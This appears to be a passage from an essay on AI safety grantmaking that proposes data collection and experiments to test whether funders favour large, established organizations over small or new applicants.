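| Other funders handle small grants | Small applicants get money after a referral | Little change |
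| The funder prefers established groups | Established groups do better than equally good new ones, even when staff have time | Little change |

To test whether funders favour large, established organizations, a dataset would need a row for every application, including those that failed. Each row would give the amount requested and granted, the applicant's age and budget, any earlier grants from the same funder, and a quality rating from a reviewer who didn't know the applicant's size or age. Blind ratings won't always be possible, because a proposal often reveals who wrote it. But without them, a reviewer's preference for familiar names would affect both the ratings and the funding decisions, and comparing equally rated applicants would hide that preference.

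The dataset should also mark proposals that a grantmaker asked for. 80,000 Hours describes how grantmakers track down projects and encourage people to apply. Such proposals have already passed an informal test. If grantmakers mostly approach organizations they know, those organizations will have high acceptance rates even if the formal review is fair.

An analyst would need about 290 applications in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 30% and 20%. A large funder could probably supply that many from a year or two of records, with names removed and amounts given in ranges. SFF is especially well placed to do this, because an analyst could use its Recommenders' marginal-value curves to tell whether small organizations got less because the Recommenders thought less of them or because those organizations had less use for more money.

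Grantmakers could also log the time they spend on each proposal, to test the evaluation-cost argument's assumption that a large grant takes about as many hours as a small one. If hours instead rose with the square root of the amount, a $1.6m grant would take eight times as long as a $25,000 one, because it is 64 times as large. If the large grant took 40 hours, the small one would take 5, at a cost of $750, or 3% of the grant instead of 24%. The log would have to include rejected proposals, since a funder that spends little time on each small grant may still spend a lot of time reading the small proposals it rejects.

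A funder could randomly assign half of its small, low-risk proposals to a two-hour review and the rest to the normal process, then compare the projects' results a year later. If the quick reviews picked projects just as well, the length of the normal process would be a poor reason to make few small grants.

BlueDot took over the evaluations for Coefficient's career grants in May 2026 and the final decisions in September, so the number of grants can be compared before and after each change. If the number rose in May, extra evaluators were probably the reason. A rise only in September would suggest that BlueDot had different standards or more freedom to approve grants than Coefficient did.

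The comparison needs a control because AI safety funding was growing quickly anyway. Suppose acceptance rose from 10% to 16% in the career program and from 10% to 13% in a similar program that stayed with its old funder. The transfer would account for three of the six percentage points, if acceptance would otherwise have risen equally in both programs. BlueDot also changed who could apply, so the comparison should include only applicants eligible under both sets of rules.

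Favaloro's new team is another case of a funder adding grantmakers. Coefficient went on to make many more AI grants in 2025, but their average size hardly differed from the older figure. This is some evidence against the idea that more staff would naturally lead to smaller grants, but it isn't a clean test because the budget also grew. A funder with twice the staff and twice the money has no more staff time per dollar than before.

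A fall in funding would be better evidence of whether funders favour large, established organizations. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) collects questions that Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, wrote for a strategy summit in October, along with comments from about five people. Chen first asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading AI companies will lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter, who would have guessed higher, reported that Claude put the chance at 10%. Chen suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz and donors who work at AI companies have much of their wealth tied to AI, so several funders' budgets could fall at once.

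If funding fell while the funders kept their staff, grantmakers would have more time for each dollar. If lack of time keeps small projects out today, grants should then become smaller, and more of them should go to new groups. If funders instead prefer established organizations, they would cut the newcomers first. An analyst would have to look only at decisions made after the fall, because earlier multi-year grants would keep supporting the old recipients in either case.
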